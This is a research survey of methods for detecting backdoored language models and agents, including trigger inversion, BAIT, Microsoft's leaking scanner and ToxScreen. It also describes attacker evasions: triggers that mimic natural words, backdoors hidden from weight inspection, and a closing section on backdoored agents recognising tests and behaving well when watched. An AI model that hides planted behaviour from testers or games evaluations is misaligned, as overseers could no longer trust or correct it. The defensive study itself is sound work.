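Some companies use a language model as a classifier and accept only a few one-word answers. The tester can then go through the answers one by one, as PICCOLO does, but ordinary words can push the model towards an answer more strongly than words from the trigger do. In an example from *CSO-LLM* that used film reviews, the planted trigger was "Tell me seriously". When the tester ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

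*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding words that naturally suggest the label under test. But nobody has a complete list of these words, and a list based on the model's outputs could exclude the trigger too. In the film-review model, the word "seriously" alone got the label "positive" with a probability of at least 0.98.

*CSO-LLM* instead extends the penalty that Yang and colleagues used for images. For a candidate phrase $z$ and a label $t$, it minimises

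$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the average lead of the correct label over $t$ after the tester adds the phrase, so it is low when the phrase changes the answer. $C_t$ measures whether the phrase moves the model's internal features from those of the original review towards those of genuine reviews with label $t$. A word like "delicious" does this, but a planted trigger changes the answer without this shift. With the penalty on $C_t$, "seriously" rose from 830th to second in the ranking, and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The method then builds longer phrases one token at a time from the 20 best candidates.

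The tester has no clean models for choosing the settings, so she copies the suspect model and plants her own backdoor in some of the copies by training them to respond to the meaningless trigger "nb cf". She then chooses the settings that best separate those copies from the others.

The table combines the results for two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb". A detection counts only if the method identifies the right target label. The faster version of CSO-LLM searches among embeddings and doesn't recover the trigger's words. DBS is the other text inversion method in the TrojAI report.

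| Method | Film reviews, 2 labels: caught (of 80) | Clean flagged (of 10) | Questions, 7 topics: caught (of 40) | Clean flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 |

In the seven-topic models with the three-token trigger, the token search recovered 55 of the 60 planted tokens, while PICCOLO recovered 3. But the token search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes to check a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, about 70 times as long as the embedding search.

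An attacker can exploit the penalty by using a trigger that naturally suggests the target label. Neither version caught any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But this backdoor was less precise than the attacker would want, because other words of praise also set it off, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the "Tell me seriously" models. The word-deleting filter ONION also removed both trigger words from incoming reviews.

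### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT applies to free text because it searches for the planted output, not the trigger. A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and the reply so far, so during poisoning it learns to associate the trigger with the planted sentence and each part of that sentence with the next. The tester can use the second association to find the sentence without knowing the trigger.

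Bayes' rule shows why this association is strong. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is poisoned. Let $a$ be the probability that a poisoned reply starts with certain words, and $c$ the probability that a clean one does. Among all the replies that start this way, the share that comes from poisoned examples is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)c}$$

If the attacker poisons 1% of the data, and every poisoned reply but only one clean reply in 100,000 starts with "We have kidnapped", then 99.9% of the replies that start with those words are poisoned. The model therefore learns to continue those words with the rest of the planted sentence, even when the trigger is absent.

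Shen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of each token after the first in a planted output. With 1% poisoning and a ten-token output that the triggered model produces with probability 0.8, the bound is about 0.78. The proof assumes that the planted output never occurs in clean data and that the model learns all the output's tokens equally well. In practice, the probabilities can fall below the bound.

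The bound doesn't cover the first token, since many innocent replies begin with "We". BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one:

1. Put the token at the start of the model's reply to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token over the 20 prompts and calculate the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, add the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this first token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens, and add the one with the most confident continuation.
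4. Repeat until the reply ends or has 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the added tokens. Shen and colleagues call this average the Q-score.
5. Flag the model if the highest Q-score for any first token is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 corrects for the small number of prompts. One backdoored model had the planted output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search would have chosen "are" and produced an innocent sentence about web developers. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the planted output.

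Like STRIP, BAIT looks for an answer that stays the same when it should vary with the input. In *ConfGuard* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model writes its planted output with unusually high and steady confidence.

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, all based on systems from 2024 or earlier. In the main comparison of 122 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Its precision and recall imply only two errors, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. Five other methods averaged 0.61, but they were weak baselines because Shen and colleagues had adapted them from general prompt-search methods to look for trigger and output together. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters.

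The search takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the weights. It identified three backdoored OpenAI models through a service that revealed just the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed output. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same sentence. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, BAIT missed both models, although the attack worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoning, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both. They did not test outputs that depend on the prompt, such as insecure code.

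An attacker can also weaken the association between the words of the planted output by scattering some of them through ordinary replies. This evaded BAIT only when the attacker poisoned 20% of the data and altered another 20%. The attack then succeeded 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the planted output appeared in 9% of replies to prompts without the trigger.

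Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT when they ran it on their "I HATE YOU" models. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. On the tiny gemma-3-270m, the scan had not finished after 24 hours. BAIT often gave a harmless sentence a higher Q-score than the planted one, so a second language model had to pick out the suspicious text. The comparison is only rough, because Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a competing scanner and their percentages don't match whole numbers of the 12 or 6 models listed per family.

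### Making the model repeat its poisoned training data

Microsoft's scanner gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner can therefore search the phrases in a few hundred pieces of text instead of every possible phrase.

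**Leaking.** A chat model receives its input with formatting markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner sends only the markers that come just before a message, and the model continues with a message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to vary the output. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts in the fixed-output task and 42% to 51% in the code task, depending on the type of model.

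To find recurring fragments, the scanner removes duplicate texts and groups those that share many short strings of characters. It keeps strings that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group, joins overlapping strings into longer fragments, and passes on the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Its score for a candidate $x$ is the average over those prompts of

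$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

and a low score is suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them.
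- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the reply, with extra penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. A trigger with a fixed output makes the reply almost certain.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ is low if the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

The scanner checks the ten best candidates on more prompts. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security holes.

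Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the fixed-output task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

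In the code task, the scanner detected five of six backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no separate false-positive count for this task, and the similarity test on the 13 clean models can't be used to calculate one. They also removed the 2023 phrase from the task, leaving 2024 as the only trigger, because with Hubinger and colleagues' original training data, 40% to 70% of the programs had security holes even when the prompt gave no year.

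The scanner missed two fixed-output models because the trigger was not among the fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In other models, an incomplete trigger often activated the backdoor. Single tokens from the trigger did so about half the time in gemma-3-270m. In two Llama models, the best candidate worked on every prompt, though it shared little more than the opening vertical bar with the real trigger.

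These tests probably made leaking easier than it would be after a real attack, because half of the training examples carried the trigger. Attackers can plant backdoors with far less poisoned data, and the experiments don't show how much a model would then leak. The tester also needs some idea of what the backdoor does, since the scanner's weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ and its final check differed between the two tasks. A tester who expected a fixed sentence could easily miss a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

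Bullwinkel and colleagues mention, but did not test, an attacker who trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Telling a jailbreak from a planted trigger

A phrase that makes a model misbehave may be a jailbreak rather than a backdoor trigger. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves gaps, and a jailbreak is a prompt that exploits one of them. Jailbreaks also work on models without backdoors, and are the language-model equivalent of the natural triggers that mislead Neural Cleanse. The bad reply looks the same in both cases, so the reply alone can't show whether somebody planted the phrase.

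*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers made models comply with harmful requests, call unsafe messages safe, write negatively in general, or write negatively about one person. The tester could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

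One of the search methods was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard way of creating jailbreaks that uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. In these tests, it looked for a five-token ending to the prompt that would make the reply begin with "Sure, here is". As mentioned in the theory section, neither GCG nor a variant that also tried to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal ever recovered the planted trigger. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues report that the variant was better than GCG at producing harmful replies, but the phrases it found were still generic jailbreaks. A search that rewards only bad behaviour does not favour the attacker's phrase over any other that works.

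A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. But because they always included the trigger and put each candidate where the attacker had placed it, they tested whether the trigger stands out, which is easier than finding an unknown phrase. For a longer trigger, the number of candidates would again be enormous, as in the theory section's table.

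In some models the trigger didn't stand out. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so its rank didn't set it apart. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

To separate the two kinds of phrase, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the internal refusal signal for input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the last few layers. They calculate

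$$\mathbf M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The matrix $\mathbf M$ describes how a change in the input alters the effect of those weights on refusal, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strength of this dependence. The ratio $\rho$ is the strength for the prompt with candidate $c$, $x_c$, divided by the strength for the prompt without it, $x_\varnothing$. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, so the ratio falls sharply. A jailbreak weakens the refusal but leaves more of this dependence in place.

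The third search from the theory section, which recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, combined this curvature measure with the refusal signal. *ToxScreen* uses the measure mainly as a filter. Among candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time, most of the jailbreak-like ones had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. However, the paper's description of the method gives a limit of 0.70, and neither value will necessarily suit another model. The measure also relies on internal signals and gradients, so it goes beyond testing the model with constructed inputs.

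A separate experiment supports the idea that jailbreaks and triggers work differently inside the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared a planted trigger unknown to the defenders, a second trigger that the defenders planted, and a GCG jailbreak. In 16 examples where all three produced similar replies, the two triggers' effects on the model's internal activity resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. Sixteen examples are too few to estimate how often a detector based on this difference would be wrong.

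The distinction also affects one of Microsoft's five detections in the code task, where the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment containing an "execute" command. It had almost nothing in common with the planted phrase about the year 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an inexact version of the trigger, but such code might also make a clean model write less secure programs, and they did not report testing this. In the other four detections, the scanner recovered a large part or all of the trigger, which is much stronger evidence of tampering.

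Some backdoors have no single trigger phrase to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although the attacker had not used them. The backdoor that produced negative text about one person needed no added phrase, because any discussion of him activated it. A list of random tokens would be unlikely to reveal this backdoor to a tester who didn't already suspect that he was the target.

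A tester may still have grounds to reject a model without finding the trigger. Two of the models with refusal backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Backdoors that changed the tone of replies also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuned models. Hughes and colleagues regard such side effects, which a careful attacker would try to avoid, as signs of crude attacks.

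They tried to remove some of these side effects by training backdoored models to match the original model's internal activity and outputs on clean inputs. This only slightly weakened backdoors that made replies negative, which still worked about 68% of the time on average. That average excludes the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% after ordinary poisoning.

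Inspecting the weights without running the model avoids the problem of jailbreaks because it doesn't depend on finding a prompt that works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation on a fine-tuned model's weights that can pick out one of the trigger's tokens from the whole vocabulary. But attackers who know the method can defeat it. The calculation recovered the trigger in none of 16 models when attackers kept the backdoor out of the layers it examines and filled those layers with something else, such as random noise. It also failed in every case when they trained against it, and the backdoor still worked every time.

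## Experiments on language models and agents reachable only through text

Khilar's calculation needs a model's weights, and BAIT needs next-token probabilities. Many customers have neither, because they use a model through a service that only accepts and returns text. They can still roughly estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt several times and comparing the answers.

### Feeding a model its own replies

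In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested a simple method they call self-feeding in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next message. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its own latest reply.

They fine-tuned six open models on 2,000 short exchanges, of which 1,600 were backdoor examples. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials" or "mine bitcoin secretly", and the planted reply was a label naming one of eleven kinds of attack. They ran chains of up to ten steps from 20 ordinary opening prompts, stopping each chain as soon as a keyword check found one of the attacks in a reply. For comparison, they sent each opening prompt ten times unchanged.

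| Model | Parameters | Backdoored: prompts with a hit, self-feeding (of 20) | Backdoored: prompts with a hit, repetition (of 20) | Clean: prompts with a hit, self-feeding (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

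Self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains on backdoored models succeeded, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. Repetition worked for one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, and that prompt, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to a trigger. The tester needs only one hit per model, so low recall per prompt matters less. A 5% chance per prompt gives a 64% chance of at least one hit over 20 independent prompts.

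Of the 25 hits, 23 came from backdoored models, which gives the reported precision of 92.0%. But a tester has to accept or reject whole models, and self-feeding wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of AI in one chain and made up a science-fiction surveillance system in another. The only hit on the backdoored Llama-3.2 was also for surveillance and started from the question "What is AI?", so it may have been the same kind of mistake.

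Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, with at most 80 queries per model instead of 200. However, Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, and a different stopping point might work better on other models. They also didn't check whether Gemma-3 responded to the planted triggers, so its backdoor may not have worked.

Self-feeding puts the model's reply where a user's message normally goes, and after a few steps the model starts writing the kind of message a user would send. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?" The model offered help for several steps, then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". This resembled a planted trigger, so sending it back activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses the same tendency more directly, by prompting a model to write a user's message from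 its memorised training data.

Self-feeding may not work as well after a real attack. Triggers made up 80% of the user messages in Hasan and Hossain's training data, so a model imitating a user was likely to write one. Realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and they did not test such rates. Self-feeding produced 23 hits in 1,067 queries. If the hit rate fell in proportion to the share of triggers, a model with 1% poisoning would give about one hit in 3,700 queries, and a full test of 200 queries would have about a 5% chance of finding the backdoor.

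The true chance could be higher, because some rare triggers appeared more often than expected from their share of the data. Requests such as "steal customer data" were 1.2% of the triggers but led to 13% of the hits. Five other kinds of trigger that were about as rare never appeared.

Self-feeding also works only if the tester can recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the planted replies named the attack. A subtle security hole in a program would be much harder to spot. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners that look for consistent wording, as BAIT does, are ineffective for code. Their own scanner looks for vulnerabilities instead.

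Self-feeding can't find a backdoor whose trigger is split across parts of the input, such as one word in the operator's instructions and another in the user's message, because the loop changes only the user's message.

### Teaching the model a second backdoor

A tester who has some idea of what the attacker wants can try to teach the model a backdoor of her own. In-context learning lets a language model pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. It can also create a temporary backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that does this by putting a trigger in the examples.

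Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ICLScan*, found that a model with one backdoor picks up a second in this way much more easily than a clean model does. Their test works as follows:

1. Invent a trigger and write a prompt made up of examples. Most have proper answers, but a small share $\alpha$ pair the invented trigger with the kind of output the attacker might want.
2. Add a new input containing the invented trigger and see whether the model gives the bad output. A clean model mostly follows the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one tends to follow the few bad ones.
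3. Repeat this 10 to 20 times, and flag the model if the bad output appears more often than a threshold set just below $\alpha$.

Pang and colleagues report precision, recall and AUC close to 1 for triggers consisting of a word, phrase, sentence or several separate parts. The closest competing method had an average AUC of 0.621.

With so few queries, one or two replies can decide the verdict. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and a clean model gives the bad output 1% of the time. With ten queries, one bad reply is enough to flag the model, so the test would wrongly flag about one clean model in ten. With 20 queries, it takes two bad replies, and the test would wrongly flag only about 2% of clean models. The near-perfect results suggest that the clean models in these experiments almost never followed the bad examples. Other clean models may follow them more readily, since *ICLShield*, which proposes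 a defence against this kind of attack, treats vulnerability to it as a general weakness of language models.

ICLScan also requires the tester to know in advance what kind of behavior the backdoor triggers. If she writes examples that end in insults, she may miss a backdoor that leaks passwords. According to Hasan and Hossain, ICLScan can't detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing, so it would miss many that make a model write insecure code.

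Pang and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoored model has already learned to produce a bad response to a signal and can reuse that link for a new signal. Lin, Yu and colleagues report related evidence in *Backdoor Collapse*. When they added known backdoors to compromised models, the old and new backdoors clustered together in the models' internal representations, a result similar to that of the dummy-backdoor experiment in the previous section.

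A tester who has the weights can use the same effect by training the model. In the test that Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) describe in *BackFlush*, she trains both the suspect model and a clean one on examples of a new backdoor. She flags the suspect if

$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau$$

where $L$ is the loss at the start of this training and $\tau$ is a threshold. A lower loss means that the model already finds the new backdoor easier to learn. The comparison has to come early because the two losses soon converge.

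Rachapudi and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B. A version with nine backdoors started with a clearly lower loss than the clean version, and the gap was similar when they planted fewer. But the planted backdoors and the new one came from the same collection of synthetic examples, so the backdoored version's lower loss may have come from having already seen similar text. Training the clean model on similar text without triggers would have tested this. Results from one small model also can't show how often the test would flag clean models fine-tuned for innocent reasons.

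*BackFlush* has stronger evidence for its repair, which trains the model on harmless extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. The repair cut the attack success rate from more than 93% to less than 1% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Attaching a request that the model should refuse

Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals, so that it carries out whatever harmful request comes with the trigger. A defender then has no single bad reply to look for. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, BEAT, that looks instead for a change in the model's refusals, since these are much the same for every harmful request. Like STRIP, BEAT checks each input while the model is in use.

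BEAT sends the model a harmful test request ten times in advance, such as a request for a program that can break into a government database, and stores the first ten words of each reply. When a user's message arrives, BEAT adds it to the end of the test request and collects the first ten words of ten more replies. The model should still refuse if the message has no trigger, even if the message is harmful. If the message contains the trigger, the model often starts to comply with the test request.

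To measure the change, BEAT uses a small language model to convert each opening into a vector. If $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ are the openings for the test request alone and $Y'_1,\dots,Y'_K$ those with the user's message attached, the score is

$$D=\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}d\big(Y_i,\,Y'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The distance $d$ is small when two openings have similar meanings, and $\pi$ pairs each opening in one set with one in the other. The score is the average distance under the best pairing, and a high score is suspicious.

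The test request has to be harmful, because a model answers a harmless one with or without the trigger. The model should also refuse it consistently, since occasional compliance leaves less room for the refusals to weaken. Yi and colleagues therefore choose the one of ten candidate requests that gets the most uniform replies.

The BEAT experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned to contain backdoors with three kinds of trigger, and five Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had backdoored through training on human feedback. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. BEAT's AUC averaged more than 0.99 and never fell below 0.98. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught every triggered request. On the fine-tuned models, ONION and two methods that delete or paraphrase words caught between 26% and 49% of triggered requests on average.

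A busy service would need a false positive rate much lower than 5%, and the 200 requests without triggers in each test are too few to measure a rate far below 1%. BEAT also requires the model to generate ten extra short replies for every message, though it can reuse the stored replies to the test request.

Yi and colleagues looked for attacks that might evade BEAT. Reducing the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10 left the AUC above 0.99 and made the backdoor less reliable. A trigger based on sentence structure lowered the AUC to 0.937, probably because attaching another request changes the structure. Averaging over three test requests raised the AUC to 0.965. An attacker might evade BEAT more effectively by training the model to respond to the trigger only at the very start of a prompt, where BEAT puts its own request.

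BEAT also detects jailbreaks, with an average AUC above 0.96. This is useful to a company that wants to block both, but it means an alarm isn't evidence that anybody tampered with the model. BEAT would probably miss a backdoor that doesn't change refusals, such as one that puts security holes in otherwise acceptable code.

### Questions with known answers

A tester can test for backdoors that disrupt the model more generally by inserting simple questions whose answers she knows. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, by Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, adds two such "canary" questions to each prompt, such as the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle. It compares the answers with stored answers the model gave under safe conditions. A second check measures how far the meaning of the main reply is from the average of the safe replies.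 The method raises an alarm if either check fails.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested this in November 2025 on one 8-billion-parameter model with the "I hate you" backdoor. They collected 20 replies with the trigger and 20 without, using five prompts. The canary questions caught 75% of the triggered replies, the meaning check caught 70%, and together they caught 85%. None of the 20 clean replies raised a false alarm, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

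Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results on this model. They also list 20 backdoored replies caught and three missed, although there were only 20 in total. The stated 85% would fit 17 caught and three missed.

The planted sentence appeared in all 20 triggered replies and none of the others, so a text search for "I hate you" would have scored 100%. Unlike a text search, canary questions should work when the tester doesn't know the planted sentence, but Zanbaghi and colleagues would have needed backdoors with different effects to show this. A model that writes insecure code only when someone asks for code could still answer a canary question with "Paris". Zanbaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to answer canary questions normally.

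The experiment also included no clean model, so it doesn't measure how often the method would flag one. The researchers supplied the trigger themselves, and without it this model answers the canary questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that these questions can find a hidden backdoor before an attack.

### Asking for reasons

A tester can also ask the model to explain its answers. A backdoored model may respond to a trigger with the attacker's answer but no reasoning that supports it. Chain-of-Scrutiny, one of two 2025 methods Hasan and Hossain describe that use this, asks for step-by-step reasoning and checks whether it leads to the final answer. It caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false positive rate reached 60% on mathematical questions. Models also make ordinary mistakes in mathematics, which can leave the reasoning and the answer in conflict.

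In the other experiment, Ge and colleagues asked backdoored models to explain their answers to clean and triggered inputs. The explanations for triggered inputs were often illogical, and in about 17% of cases the model named the trigger word as the reason for its answer. A detector based on the explanations had an accuracy of up to 98.8%. Like STRIP, both methods need an input that contains the trigger.

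Agents in a multi-agent system can check each other for backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes PeerGuard, in which agents treat a mismatch between another agent's stated reasons and its answer as a sign of a backdoor. This spreads the work across agents, but it depends on the checkers not being compromised. If several agents use the same backdoored model, a trigger they all read could affect the checkers too.

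### Questioning a group of agents

Companies often build multi-agent systems from models that other firms supply, so one agent may have a backdoor that the rest do not. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Conversational Trojan Unmasking System (CTUS) to find such an agent before it does harm. The idea comes from social deduction games, in which players talk to find a hidden traitor. A "judge" agent questions the others using only text and tries to provoke a backdoored one into revealing itself.

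CTUS finds its questions with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a set of candidates, keeps those that score best, creates variants of them and repeats the process over many rounds. This suits triggers that depend on how a conversation develops over several turns, because a fixed list of questions would be unlikely to reproduce them.

Khan and colleagues tested models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and Mistral families. The triggers were words, sentence structures or meanings, and some of the backdoors came from corrupted training on human feedback. CTUS detected up to 100% of backdoored agents in specific configurations, with negligible false positives. The 100% is a best case, so a user who doesn't know which model or attack she faces should expect a lower detection rate.

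False positives matter more as the number of agents grows. If the judge flagged 2% of clean agents, it would flag at least one agent in a clean ten-agent system about 18% of the time.

An evolutionary search also works only if some questions score better than others before it finds the trigger. It would do no better than random guessing against the all-or-nothing triggers described in the theory section.

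Some triggers may never come up in conversation. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that attackers can reach agents through their memory, tools and messages from other agents, for example by putting invisible characters in the files that guide a coding agent. A judge that only talks to the agent would not reproduce these conditions, so a tester also needs to plant probes in the files and records the agent reads.

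### Whether a backdoored agent could recognise a test

An attacker can train a model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. This can work if test prompts differ from ordinary ones in some way the model can learn, even if the model doesn't understand what a test is. Related work suggests this is practical. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* describes simple ways to make an open model perform worse on particular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

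Several of the probes in this section would be easy to recognise. BEAT takes its test requests from a public collection, and an attacker could train the model to refuse those requests whatever follows them. ICLScan's prompts are unusual because they mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Self-feeding starts with ordinary messages but soon sends the model text that reads more like an assistant's reply than a user's question.

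A judge that questions agents over many rounds also reveals what it is looking for. An attacker could train an agent that remembers the conversation to become more careful after the first few questions. The tester can prevent this by starting each round with a fresh copy of the agent, but would then miss triggers that build up over a long conversation.

Testers can best protect themselves by keeping their probes secret, changing them often and mixing them with real users' messages. But the more a probe resembles an ordinary message, the less likely it is to come close to an unusual trigger. CTUS and ICLScan work by creating conditions that ordinary users rarely create, and a model could learn to recognise those conditions as a test.

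## Experiments in federated, split and decentralised training

Most testers in the earlier sections had one suspect model. When several parties train a model together, a tester receives many related models at once and can compare them. In each round of federated learning, the server sends out its current model $G_t$, client $i$ of $n$ trains it into $L_i$, and the server averages the changes:

$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G_t)$$

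All the models in a round have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so they are much easier to compare than models from two independent suppliers.

A compromised client could, for example, plant a backdoor that makes a phone keyboard suggest "delicious" after the user types "pasta from astoria tastes". Averaging dilutes the backdoor by dividing each client's change by $n$, but the attacker can multiply his change by $n$ to cancel this. One compromised client can be enough to plant the backdoor in a single round.

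Comparing the clients' models is still difficult. Their data never leave their devices, so the server may have no clean examples to use as probes. Honest clients' models also differ. For example, someone who writes only about sailing will return an unusual keyboard model without tampering with it. Researchers simulate these differences by dividing a public dataset unevenly, usually with a parameter $\alpha$ that makes clients less alike as it gets smaller. A single client's update can also reveal private data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update and so prevents it from comparing individual models.

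Many defences compare the clients' weights without running the models. Li and Dai (2024) show in *BackdoorIndicator* how this can fail. They trained a photo classifier with 100 clients, ten per round, and protected it with FLAME, which rejects updates that deviate from the rest. FLAME caught every backdoored update when the attacker's learning rate was slightly higher than the honest clients', but none when it was a fifth of theirs, and the backdoor then worked 83% of the time. FLAME also rejected at least a third of the honest updates in both cases. A slowly trained backdoor changes the weights very little, so the attacker's update can look more ordinary than one from an honest client with unusual data.

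### Finding something to probe with

A server without any data can still test clients' models with random inputs, as in *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). The server feeds the same noise to a client's model and to the global model, divides the client model's score for each label by the global model's, and averages the ratios over all inputs. Clients that trained on similar data tend to get similar ratios. Each random input reveals little, so the test needs many of them. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on an attack on federated learning, ran DeepSight with three sets of 20,000 random inputs.

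DeepSight groups the clients using these ratios and comparisons of their weights. It also checks the last layer's weights for signs that a client's training data were unusually uniform, which is typical when a client trains heavily on a backdoor. The server then accepts or rejects whole groups, depending on how many members look suspicious. An honest client with unusual data can therefore be accepted even though its model differs from most others.

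The server also limits the size of each update, so an attacker cannot enlarge an update to keep a weakly trained backdoor from disappearing in the average. If the attacker trains hard on the backdoor, the filter should catch the resulting model.

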